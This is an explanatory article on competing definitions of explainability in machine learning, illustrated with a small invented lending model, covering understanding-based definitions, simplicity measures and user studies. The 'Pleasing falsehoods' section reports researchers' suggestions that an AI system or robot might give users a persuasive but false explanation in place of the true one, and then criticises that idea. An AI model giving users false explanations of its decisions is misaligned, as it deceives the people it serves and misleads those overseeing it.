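# Definitions of Explainability in Machine Learning: Quantitative Indicators and Qualitative Explanations

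## What there is to explain in a model's decision

Explainability in machine learning is roughly how far someone can explain a model's decisions to another person. Lenders use learned models to decide who gets credit, courts use them to estimate who will reoffend, and the people concerned often want to know why a decision went against them. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the research field that tries to answer them, has no agreed definition of explainability. Some researchers define it as a quantity that a computer can calculate, such as the size of a model or how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour. Others define it as a person's understanding of why the model made its decision.

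### From data to a decision

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes how this works in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. Someone collects past cases, each pairing an input (what a bank knew about a borrower) with an outcome (whether the borrower repaid). The items in the input are called features. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters until the function's predictions are as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. A second set of cases, not used in this procedure, shows whether the function also predicts well for other borrowers.

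The model usually outputs a numerical score for a new applicant. The lender turns this score into a decision by choosing a threshold and refusing everyone whose score reaches it, so every refusal depends partly on a human choice that is not in the model's parameters.

This procedure doesn't produce reasons. Training selects parameters for low error, and in a model with millions of them, a single parameter usually doesn't correspond to any consideration a loan officer would recognise. An engineer could give an applicant a complete and correct printout of every parameter and multiplication behind a score, and the applicant would learn nothing from it. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in distinguishing this kind of opacity from secrecy. A proprietary system may be perfectly clear to its makers, while other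 systems are too complex for anyone to understand, so disclosure removes the secrecy but not the complexity.

A model with low error can also base its predictions on a bad reason. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. In the data, these patients did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

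### A lending model small enough to check by hand

Commercial credit scoring is not always opaque. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, a method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and Lipton notes that the company gives interpretability as a motive. An invented model can be simpler still and already cause trouble. Take a lender who looks at three features, each either 0 or 1: low income (A), a recent missed payment (B) and a short credit history (C). The score is

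score = 0.1 + 0.6 × max(A, B) + 0.1 × C

where max(A, B) is the larger of the two values, and therefore 1 if the applicant has a low income, a missed payment or both. The lender refuses at a score of 0.5 or more. Call this the lending model. It has only four possible scores.

| Low income or missed payment (or both) | Short credit history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 | approval |
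| no | yes | 0.2 | approval |
| yes | no | 0.7 | refusal |
| yes | yes | 0.8 | refusal |

One applicant has all three marks against them, so the input is (1, 1, 1). The score is 0.8, and the lender refuses. The reference input is (0, 0, 0), which has a score of 0.1. Many tests of explanations "remove" a feature to see how the score changes. Because the formula needs a value for every feature, the tester replaces the removed feature's value with the one from the reference input.

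The formula is deliberately odd in two ways. A low income and a missed payment together add no more to the score than either one alone. A short credit history changes the score but never the decision.

### One decision or the whole model

A regulator may want to know how the lender treats applicants in general. The lending model refuses everyone with a low income or a recent missed payment, and nobody else. Researchers call a complete rule like this a global explanation. The refused applicant wants a local explanation, which covers a single decision, and local explanations do not carry over from one applicant to another. An applicant whose only mark is low income, (1, 0, 0), is refused because of it, since without that mark the score falls from 0.7 to 0.1. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), a higher income would not change the decision, because the missed payment alone keeps the score at 0.8. Lipton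 similarly warns that moving a single pixel may greatly change a saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels on which an image model's output most depends.

Räz shows that even "why did the lender refuse me?" can be several questions. Without a contrast, it covers the entire history behind the prediction, including the data and training. With a contrast (why refusal and not approval?), it is about what separates the inputs that lead to refusal from those that lead to approval. A still narrower question is which inputs close to the applicant's own would have led to approval, and that is probably the one that matters to someone who plans to apply again. Räz recommends stating both what is to be explained and what explains it. Even applicants with no interest in a model's parameters may get a better answer from someone who has examined them.

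Explanations of a decision take a few standard forms. An attribution gives each feature a share of the difference between the model's score for this input and its score for a reference input. If the difference is 0.7 for the refused applicant, the attribution might assign 0.3 to low income, 0.3 to the missed payment and 0.1 to the short credit history. A rationale names a set of features as the reasons, without numbers, such as "low income and a missed payment". A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Here, the applicant would have got the loan with neither a low income nor a missed payment. The attribution includes credit history and the counterfactual doesn't, but both are correct because the attribution divides up the score, while the counterfactual concerns the decision.

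### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

If a model is simple enough, people can read such answers off the model itself. Otherwise, someone has to add an explanation afterwards. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) call a model "interpretable" only if its decision logic is explicit and small enough for a person to follow, and they call explanations added afterwards "post-hoc". They prefer interpretable models where feasible. Nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of large language models and many other modern systems, so post-hoc methods are often the only option.

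An explanation added to a model can leave out how the model reached its decision. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, illustrates this with an analogy from Rudin and colleagues. A black-box estate agent names a price for a house without explaining it. An agent who works like a saliency map adds that the price comes from the roof and the backyard, but does not say how. Readable models also have gaps. Leblanc points out that a predictor does not display its counterfactuals or the relative importance of its features, so somebody has to work these out. The lending formula, for example, fits on one line, but most applicants would still want to know what would have got them the loan.

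An added explanation can also be unrelated to how the model makes its decisions. Lipton describes a design in which one model chooses actions and a second explains the strategy in words. The designers trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, so its output may be plausible and still misdescribe the first model's choices.

The earliest programs that explained their advice avoided this problem, because people had written their rules. MYCIN, a medical expert system (a program that applies hand-written rules) from the 1970s, advised doctors on infections. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, its explanations grew out of a debugging command that displayed the rule under consideration, at first in program code and then in English. The later commands WHY and HOW let a doctor move up and down the chain of rules.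 Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that where the rules adequately show why the program acted, an explanation "can simply entail printing each rule or its free-text translation". This was often not enough, because MYCIN contained no account of why a rule's conclusion followed from its conditions. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), Swartout and Moore dismissed the general approach in 1988 as the "recap as explanation" myth. When researchers later turned to learned models, they had no rules to print. The abbreviation XAI goes back to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues, but *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits its popularity to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which launched a four-year XAI programme in May 2017. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation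 added to the interest by starting a debate about a "right to explanation", as *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) notes.

### Three words without fixed meanings

Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary. Sokol and Flach list seventeen terms that the literature often uses interchangeably, among them "intelligibility", "justification" and "sensemaking". Most of the disagreement is about "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency". For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen specialists in language technology. Seven said that "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable, though even they saw explainability as the broader term. Yet ten of the fifteen associated explainability with a model's outputs, and ten associated interpretability with its inner workings. Fifteen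 interviews are too few to establish how common the confusion is, but they show that it exists among people who work with these methods professionally.

Published definitions conflict. For Leblanc, a model is interpretable to the extent that a given person can understand its decision process from the model alone, and explainability covers the methods that supply further information. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, quote three incompatible distinctions between the terms and then propose their own, in which explainability provides insights to an audience that needs them and interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense to that audience. One can therefore judge interpretability before any explanation exists under Leblanc's definition, but only after someone has produced one under Saeed and Omlin's. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds similar disagreement about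 which property implies which. Some authors hold that interpretable models are explainable by default, others that explainable models are interpretable by default but not the reverse, and many draw no distinction.

"Transparency" also has several meanings. Lipton, whose account later authors have often borrowed, distinguishes three. A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm. For a linear model, which adds up weighted features, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, but no such guarantee existed for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote.

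A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model with thousands of features keeps its guarantee about training, but nobody can simulate it. Lipton concludes that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. Decomposability is also fragile, because the "intuitive" meaning of a weight depends on what else is in the formula. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age or immunodeficiency.

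Later papers kept Lipton's terms for the three senses of transparency but changed their meanings. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines algorithmic transparency as the ability to understand the procedure by which a model generates its output. This definition concerns the finished model, whereas Lipton's concerned training. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) makes the same change while citing Lipton for its framework. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) ranks the senses so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, whereas Lipton expected people choosing between linear and deep models to trade one sense off against another. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats transparency as a property of a whole system and its governance, and also cites Lipton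 for this, although his three senses concern only models and their training.

The change of meaning affects the verdict even on the lending model. Anyone can simulate the model, and each of its parts has a plain meaning. Lipton's third sense does not apply to it because no algorithm trained it, but the model immediately meets the newer definition.

Vague terms would do less harm if each paper defined the ones it used, but few do. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11% formally defined what the explanations should achieve. The figure is approximate, since the language model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a small hand-checked sample.

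Some of the disorder comes from careless usage, but people also disagree about what to examine. Suppose the lender asks whether the lending model is explainable. One auditor could count the terms in the formula and answer yes without consulting any applicants. A second could check the explanation the lender sends out against the formula; "low income and a missed payment" would pass, but "short credit history" would not. A third could give the explanation to the refused applicant and ask what would have led to approval. An applicant who answers "a higher income" has misunderstood the decision, even though the explanation was accurate.

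Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, grant that an automatic measure would be convenient but insist on experiments with users. Zhong likewise treats the recipient's understanding as something to observe, since making a model's workings visible does not ensure it. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) goes further and denies that explainability is a technical concept. Researchers can count terms or compare explanations with models without recruiting anyone. Whether what they measure is explainability depends on whether explainability is a property of the model, of the explanation, or of the recipient's understanding.

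## Explainability as a person's understanding

Many researchers would side with the auditor who questioned the refused applicant. They consider a model explainable if people come to understand its decisions, and they think counting the terms in a formula can't establish that. But their definitions differ on what people must understand and which people must understand it.

### Four definitions, clause by clause

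Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the shortest definition. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, they define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". They adapted this from a dictionary entry for "interpret" and concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive".

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". He uses "explainability" to mean the same thing.

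Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The method explains a single prediction by fitting a small, readable model to a larger model's behaviour on similar inputs. They define explaining a prediction as presenting text or pictures "that provide qualitative understanding of the relationship between the instance's components" and the prediction. The components might be the words of an email or the features of a loan applicant.

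The most elaborate definition comes from software engineering. In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) reviewed 229 papers and then discussed the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists. They concluded that a system S is explainable only with respect to an aspect X, an addressee A and a context C. It meets their definition if and only if an explainer E gives A a body of information that "enables A to understand X of S in C". The explainer can be a person, the system itself or another piece of software.

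These wordings differ in what a person has to understand. For Miller it is the cause of a decision, and for Ribeiro and colleagues it is the relationship between inputs and output. In the lending model, a short credit history raises the applicant's score from 0.7 to 0.8 but plays no part in the refusal, so someone unaware of the credit history could fully understand the cause of the decision and still be wrong about the score. Doshi-Velez and Kim do not specify what a person has to understand. Chazette and colleagues include a placeholder for it in their definition, which the papers in their review fill with anything from a system's internal parameters to its accuracy.

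Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition refers to "a human" without specifying which one, so a model that only its programmer can follow would satisfy it. Miller's "observer" is just as unspecific. Ribeiro and colleagues discuss the audience, noting that machine-learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilities that depend on one another), while laypeople may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. But only Chazette and colleagues include the recipient in the definition itself.

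Miller's definition also doesn't require an explainer. A person may understand a decision because the model is simple or because they worked it out for themselves, and Miller treats explanation as only one of several ways to reach understanding. Under Chazette and colleagues' definition, somebody or something has to supply the information. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) states that there must be some means of producing an explanation, because one that exists only in theory helps no one. Suppose the lender keeps the formula in a drawer and employs nobody who can talk about it. The model is still highly explainable under Miller's definition to any numerate person who opens the drawer, but under Chazette and colleagues' definition it isn't explainable to the applicants at all.

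### Revisions from 2026

*In Terms of Explainability* revises Chazette and colleagues' definition. It defines an explanation as information that *contributes* to understanding, so a single message doesn't have to provide all of it. The recipient is a representative of a target group, with the background knowledge typical of that group, and the explanation has a goal, such as trust. The explanation can also come from a different system than the one being explained. In the paper's example, a smart coffee machine doesn't respond to an order, and an app later tells the customer that the machine was cleaning itself. A lender could likewise use one program to score applicants and another to write to them.

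The paper's final definition of explainability, given at the end, allows only "provably correct" information that "measurably" contributes to the recipient's understanding, on the grounds that explanations based on false information defeat the purpose. It is much more demanding than the definitions it builds on, none of which mentions proof or measurement.

Zhong, by contrast, defines explainability as a "capacity to construct and communicate an account" that is "intended to make an event or outcome understandable". The account includes reasons or causes only where there are grounds for claiming them. Because the definition doesn't require the account to be understood, a lender that sends every refused applicant a careful letter has this capacity even if all of them misread it. Whether they understand the letter is a separate property, which Zhong calls the interpretability of the explanation.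 Under the strict version in *In Terms of Explainability*, the same letter would not count as an explanation until someone had shown that it helped its readers.

### What people expect from an explanation

If explainability is a matter of people's understanding, it helps to know how people explain things to each other. Miller thought most AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about this, so he surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to give them a better basis for their work.

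He found, first, that everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, although they often leave the alternative, called the foil, unsaid. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" has many possible foils. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. A refused applicant might ask why the lender approved a neighbour whose only weakness was a short credit history. The applicant also has a short history, so it can't explain the difference. The answer is the applicant's low income and missed payment. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber hold that not all why-questions work like this, because people who ask out of curiosity sometimes want the whole causal story, with no foil in mind.

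Statistics alone make weak explanations. A student who asks why they scored 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students did too. Similarly, a default rate for "applicants like you" would probably leave a borrower wondering what it had to do with them.

People also select among an event's causes. They rarely want all of them, and even small events have too many to list. The psychologist Denis Hilton drew up the causal chain for a few-paragraph story about a fatal car accident, and it contained more than 20 events and 30 causes.

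One of Miller's examples is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. "Because of faulty seals" is a better explanation than "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere", although the explosion needed both. In Hilton's analysis, the oxygen was the more certain cause, since the seals were only a likely one. But the person explaining leaves out the oxygen on purpose because the listener already knows it is present at every launch, and it does not distinguish this launch from those that went well.

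The lender's threshold is like the oxygen. It is a true cause of the refusal, because the lender would have approved a score of 0.8 if its threshold were 0.9 instead of 0.5. But the threshold is the same for everybody, so an applicant can't learn from it what set them apart. If a regulator asks why this lender refuses twice as many people as its competitors, the answer might mention the threshold first. Whether it is right to leave out a true cause therefore depends on the question.

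Selection gets harder when an outcome has several causes and any of them would have been enough. People tend to prefer necessary causes, those without which the outcome would not have happened. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) imagined beetles that grow unusually long wings at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. The temperature is the better explanation because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Our refused applicant's low income and missed payment were each enough for a refusal, so neither was necessary, and no other single feature was necessary either.

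Chockler and Halpern proposed a formula for such cases, and Miller recommends it to AI researchers. A cause has responsibility 1/(N + 1) for an outcome, where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this cause made the difference. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), low income makes a difference only if the missed payment is removed, so N is 1 and the responsibility is 1/2. The missed payment also gets 1/2. The short credit history gets 0, since no change to the other features would make it decisive. For an applicant whose only adverse feature is low income, N is 0 and low income is fully responsible. Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested the idea on teams whose members each counted triangles in a picture and won or lost together. The formula predicted how much responsibility players assigned to each other better than a simple test of whether the result would have changed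 without that player. Applied to our applicant, the simple test would assign no responsibility to low income or the missed payment, leaving the refusal unexplained.

Finally, explanations are social. In Hilton's account, explaining is a kind of conversation and follows the same rules, such as being relevant and saying no more than necessary. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to another person. Participants who believed the listener already knew about George's character talked about the circumstances, and those who believed the listener knew the circumstances talked about George.

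Saying too much can also impair understanding. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week. When they added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme, apparently because people assumed that everything they were told mattered. The effect disappeared in a later study when participants knew that the facts had been picked at random. Mentioning the short credit history in a refusal letter might similarly weaken the applicant's grasp of the two facts that decided the case.

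One study in Miller's survey provides evidence against explaining only a selection of causes. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether the explanation was correct) and completeness (whether it covered all the causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete produced the most accurate understanding of the recommender, though they took more effort to read. Participants liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. These participants had to learn how a system worked over many recommendations, whereas most of Miller's evidence concerns single events. A selective explanation is probably better suited to someone who wants to know about one refusal than to an employee who has to deal with the model every day.

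### Three explanations of one refusal

The lender could explain its refusal of the applicant (1, 1, 1) in at least three ways. It might write to the applicant: "We refused your application because your income is low and you recently missed a payment. Either reason alone would have been enough, so we can approve a new application only when neither applies."

A loan officer, who has to answer the applicant's next question, needs a fuller explanation: "The score is 0.8, and we refuse applicants who score 0.5 or more. The score rises by 0.6 if the applicant has a low income, a missed payment, or both, so proof of a higher income won't help while the missed payment stands. The short credit history adds 0.1 and cannot change the outcome."

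This explanation is for an auditor: "The score is 0.1 + 0.6 × max(A, B) + 0.1 × C, which for this applicant is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.8. We chose the threshold of 0.5, so we refuse everyone with a low income or a missed payment and approve everyone else. Credit history affects the score but never changes the decision."

All three are true. Suppose that each recipient understands the text written for them. The definitions then give these verdicts:

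| Definition | Applicant's text | Loan officer's text | Auditor's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Miller | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | partly satisfied: credit history is missing | satisfied | satisfied |
| Chazette and colleagues | satisfied for this refusal | satisfied for this refusal and its score | satisfied for the whole model |
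| *In Terms of Explainability*, strict version | open until someone tests the applicant | open until someone tests the officer | open until someone tests the auditor |
| Zhong | satisfied, even if misread | satisfied, even if misread | satisfied, even if misread |

The applicant's text does not meet Ribeiro and colleagues' definition because the lending model's output is the score, and the text omits one of the features that produced that score. The text would meet the definition if they took the refusal as the prediction.

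The definitions differ more when the texts go to the wrong people. If an applicant who has never seen the notation "max" receives the auditor's text, the model still meets Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, because some human understands the text. But the model is less explainable under Miller's definition, and no longer explainable to this applicant under Chazette and colleagues' definition. An auditor who receives only the applicant's text will understand the refusal but cannot tell whether the lender applies the same rule to other people.

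A fourth text, "People who have missed one payment often miss another," would fail Miller's definition for any reader. It may be a good reason for the lender's policy, but it doesn't tell anyone how the lender reached this decision. Miller calls this a justification and distinguishes it from an explanation.

### How much understanding, and whose

None of these definitions specifies when the lender has explained enough. Miller refers to a degree but doesn't say what degree is enough. Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a procedure for working out what a project's explanations must achieve. The last step is to ask "how much explainability is enough for which stakeholder?" They leave the answer to negotiation within each project.

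Sokol and Flach reply that understanding has no natural cut-off, and that a continuous spectrum describes it better than a line between black boxes and explainable models. They use a light switch to distinguish two kinds of understanding. Someone with a *functional* understanding knows that the switch turns on the bulb, while someone with a *structural* understanding knows about circuits and can apply this to other devices. The applicant who knows that both marks must be gone has a functional understanding, which is enough to decide when to apply again, but the auditor needs a structural one. The purpose can therefore set a threshold even though the definition doesn't.

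In 2019, *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* predicted that each industry would eventually set a standard for what has to be explainable to whom, and that "explainable" without further detail would then refer to that standard. The idea is reasonable, but *In Terms of Explainability* was still calling for such standards in 2026. Until lending has one, two lenders can both claim to be explainable and mean very different things.

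A related complaint is that this definition makes the same model explainable to one person and not to another, when a property of a model arguably should not depend on who is examining it. If it does, the lender cannot say whether its model is explainable, only that some people have understood it.

Defenders answer that the dependence is part of the concept. Hilton observed that "explain" takes three terms, because someone explains something to someone. Philosophers mostly agree. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) compares five contemporary theories of explanation and finds that all but one, causal realism, are pragmatic, meaning roughly that what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking and why. For a causal realist, the causes of the refusal are the same whoever asks. But even a causal realist has to choose which causes to mention to the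 applicant, and whether the applicant understands them still depends on the applicant.

A property can depend on a recipient and still be precise and objective. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs and, in ordinary amounts, harmless to people, and toxicologists can measure its effects on both. "Explainable to first-time borrowers, as regards a single refusal" can be just as definite if someone fills in the blanks in Chazette and colleagues' definition. Those blanks are its main advantage over the shorter definitions.

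A lender with 100,000 applicants cannot consider each of them. *In Terms of Explainability* avoids this problem by using a representative, but a text that suits the typical applicant may still be unclear to those who read poorly or speak another language, and they may be the ones who most need the loan.

### Pleasing falsehoods

Suppose the lender writes instead: "We refused you because your credit history is short. It will get longer by itself, so please apply again in a year." The letter is polite and easy to follow, and it gives the applicant something to do, but it is false. A year later, with a longer credit history and nothing else changed, the applicant scores 0.7 and the lender refuses again.

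This letter fits Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording because it presents something in understandable terms to a human. The applicant would probably report that they understood the decision. Some researchers see a place for such explanations. Miller notes that if the aim is to win a person's trust, persuading them may matter more than conveying the true cause, and that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if it leads them to act positively. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) suggest that when a service robot has surprised its user, an explanation the user will understand or accept may be preferable to the true one, as long as it fits the behaviour the user is likely to see.

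The simplest reply is that a person can't understand a decision through a false explanation. Miller's definition requires an observer to understand the cause of the decision, and the applicant only believes in a false cause. This defends the definition but doesn't help the applicant, to whom false understanding feels the same as real understanding. Sheh and Monteath warn that users may be unable to tell whether an explanation comes from the actual decision process or from a plausible reconstruction. They insist that explanations used for legal compliance or for investigating failures give the true reason.

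Other definitions add truth as a separate condition. Ribeiro and colleagues require "local fidelity", meaning that an explanation must match how the model behaves near the input in question. The strict definition in *In Terms of Explainability* goes further and requires proof. Either condition rules out the letter about credit history. For the lending model, the proof takes one line of arithmetic. For a model with millions of parameters, a proof may be infeasible, and the definition would then imply that nobody has ever explained such a model's decisions.

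These authors argue from examples, which don't show how often pleasing but false explanations persuade people. The closest evidence in Miller's survey is the song study, where complete but unsound explanations reduced people's trust. Those listeners could compare each explanation with their own listening habits, but a refused loan applicant sees one decision and has nothing to compare the explanation with. The danger of being misled is therefore likely to be greater in lending.

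### Auditing what someone has understood

Doshi-Velez and Kim made the best-known criticism of this approach. They wrote that researchers were relying on a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They saw some value in this standard, because people are the right judges of what people can understand. But it leaves simple questions unanswered, such as whether all models of a supposedly interpretable type are equally interpretable, or how to compare a model that uses few features with one that judges each case against a few typical examples. Similarly, if one auditor finds the lender's refusal letter understandable and another does not, neither can show that the other is mistaken.

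Studies often give no definition of explainability to audit against. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviewed 105 studies of software that adjusts its own behaviour while running, and only 56 defined explainability, explicitly or implicitly.

Chazette and colleagues argue instead that defining explainability through understanding makes it measurable, because established methods, such as questionnaires and usability tests, can show what a person understands. The lender's auditor could ask 100 refused applicants with all three marks whether a higher income alone would have got them the loan, and whether a longer credit history alone would have. The correct answer to both is no. If 80 applicants get both right, another auditor can repeat the test to check that figure.

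That is a good answer to the objection that nobody can audit understanding, but someone has to choose the questions and the pass mark, and the definition includes no guidance on either. The result is also a quantitative indicator computed from people's performance, so the qualitative account relies on a measurement to make understanding auditable. *In Terms of Explainability* includes measurement in its definition but specifies no measure, and its case study consists of two invented traffic scenarios with no participants.

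Zhong describes the 2026 definitions of interpretability and explainability as working definitions, not scales of measurement, and offers the auditor a record for each claim in an explanation. The record lists the claim's source, the operation that produced it, and its assumptions and limitations. An auditor could trace "your income is low" to the 0.6 in the formula, but would find no support there for blaming the credit history. If a claim has no traceable source, the record marks it as unresolved. These records show where the lender's statements came from, but not whether the applicant understood them.

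## Explainability as simplicity of the model

Some researchers define explainability as the simplicity of the model. They count something in the finished model, such as the terms in a lending formula, and take a low count as a sign that people could follow it. They can do this without questioning the people the model affects, such as loan applicants. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same result, but researchers first have to decide what to count.

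### Rules, depth and coefficients

The usual measure of simplicity for a list of if-then rules is the number of rules. For a decision tree, a flow chart of questions that ends in a prediction, it is the depth (the largest number of questions before a prediction) or the number of leaves (end points). For a linear model, it is the number of non-zero coefficients, because a feature with a coefficient of zero doesn't affect the prediction.

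The lending model's decisions fit into a tree of depth 2 with three leaves: check for low income and, if there is none, check for a missed payment. A tree that also gives the exact score needs depth 3 and six leaves. The formula has two non-zero coefficients, 0.6 and 0.1, if max(A, B) counts as one term. But for features that are 0 or 1, max(A, B) equals A + B − AB, so the lender could equally write

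score = 0.1 + 0.6A + 0.6B − 0.6AB + 0.1C

which has four. Both versions give every applicant the same score, so the number of coefficients depends on how someone writes the model down.

A model's size also does not determine how long the explanation for each decision must be. Lipton points out that the number of nodes in a tree may grow much faster than the length of the path from the top to a single prediction. *ConceptTree* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, compares a tree with a sparse linear model, in which most weights are zero. On a harder task, the two used similar numbers of concepts, but the tree used about six conditions per decision on average, while the linear model combined evidence from many concepts at once.

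Counting a model's components can understate its complexity, because components differ in size. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares its own models, which have about 120 components, with models from an older method, RuleFit, which have 131. A typical RuleFit rule contains three or four conditions, so an auditor has more to read than the component count suggests. Rules that need decision trees of the same depth can also differ in complexity. For example, "refuse anyone with a low income or a missed payment" and "refuse anyone with exactly one of the two" both need a tree of depth 2. If all combinations of income and payment history are equally common, income alone predicts the first rule's decisions 75% of the time and the second's only 50%. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found such differences among 80 models trained to follow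 known rules, and concluded that depth alone does not control for a rule's complexity.

Researchers now apply size measures to language models too. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes small language models trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. The researchers isolated the part of the network that performs each task in a hand-picked set, and their main measure of interpretability is the average number of connections in these parts. The part that closes a quotation correctly has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to draw on a page, but it covers only one of the things the model does.

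### Counting the steps

Another option is to count the operations needed to get from an input to an output. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) counts the arithmetic and true-or-false operations that a program performs when it runs the model on one input. In the paper's example tree, each question takes three operations and the end takes two, so an input that passes through five questions takes 17 operations and one that passes through ten takes 32. By this method, the lending tree takes 5 operations for an applicant with a low income and 8 for anyone else.

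The study tested the measure on 1,000 people recruited online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried their best. Each participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on invented data with two to five features. Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no output for a given input, filling in a worksheet for the sums in the latter two models. They then predicted the output after a small change to the input, this time with no blanks to fill in. Guessing would have been right half the time on each task.

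| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. But accuracy clearly fell as operations increased only for the decision trees. The logistic regressions and the networks showed no clear trend. Their operation counts also did not overlap, so the networks may have been harder because they needed more operations or because they were networks. The count is a reasonable measure of effort, but the evidence that it predicts mistakes is limited to trees. Slack and colleagues also summarise six experiments with 900 people, in which Lage and colleagues found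 that more complex sets of rules slowed people down without making them significantly less accurate.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, let people's mistakes decide what to count. They generated 1,000 random formulas, wrote questions about how each one behaves, and collected 334 responses to an online survey. From the share of correct answers, weighted by the respondents' confidence, they fitted an equation for a formula's readability on a scale of 0 to 100:

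readability = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings of one non-arithmetic operation in another

Size is the total number of variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots. Adding a plain term such as 0.1 × D lowers predicted readability by 1.8 points, while putting a sine inside an existing cosine lowers it by 8.6. Length mattered much less than the kind of operation. The equation used to predict readability accounts for only about half of the variation in people's answers, so it is a rough guide, but unlike most measures of size, it is supported by some evidence from people.

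### Three measures for any model

It is unclear whether a model with ten rules is simpler than one with ten coefficients. *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) avoids this problem by proposing three measures of complexity that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

The first indicator is the number of features the model uses. A feature counts as used if replacing its values with values from other cases changes any prediction. The lending model uses three features if the prediction is the score, and two if it is the decision.

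The second is interaction strength, which is high when a feature's effect depends on the values of other features. One estimates the average effect of each feature separately, adds these effects up, and sees how far the sum is from the model's real output:

interaction strength = Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f₀)²

Here f(x) is the model's score for a case x, g(x) is the score from the separate effects, f₀ is the average score, and the sums run over all cases in the data. A value of 0 means that the features don't interact. If all eight possible applicants are equally common, the separate effects in the lending model add up to g = 0.25 + 0.3A + 0.3B + 0.1C. This differs from the model's score by 0.15 for every applicant, and the interaction strength is about 0.32. The interaction strength also depends on who applies. If each mark is independent of the others and affects one applicant in ten,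 few people have both a low income and a missed payment, and the interaction strength falls to about 0.05 even though the model is the same.

The third measure, main effect complexity, is the average number of parameters needed to draw each feature's separate effect with straight lines, with more weight given to influential features. It is 1 for a feature whose effect is a single straight line, as it is for the lending model as a whole.

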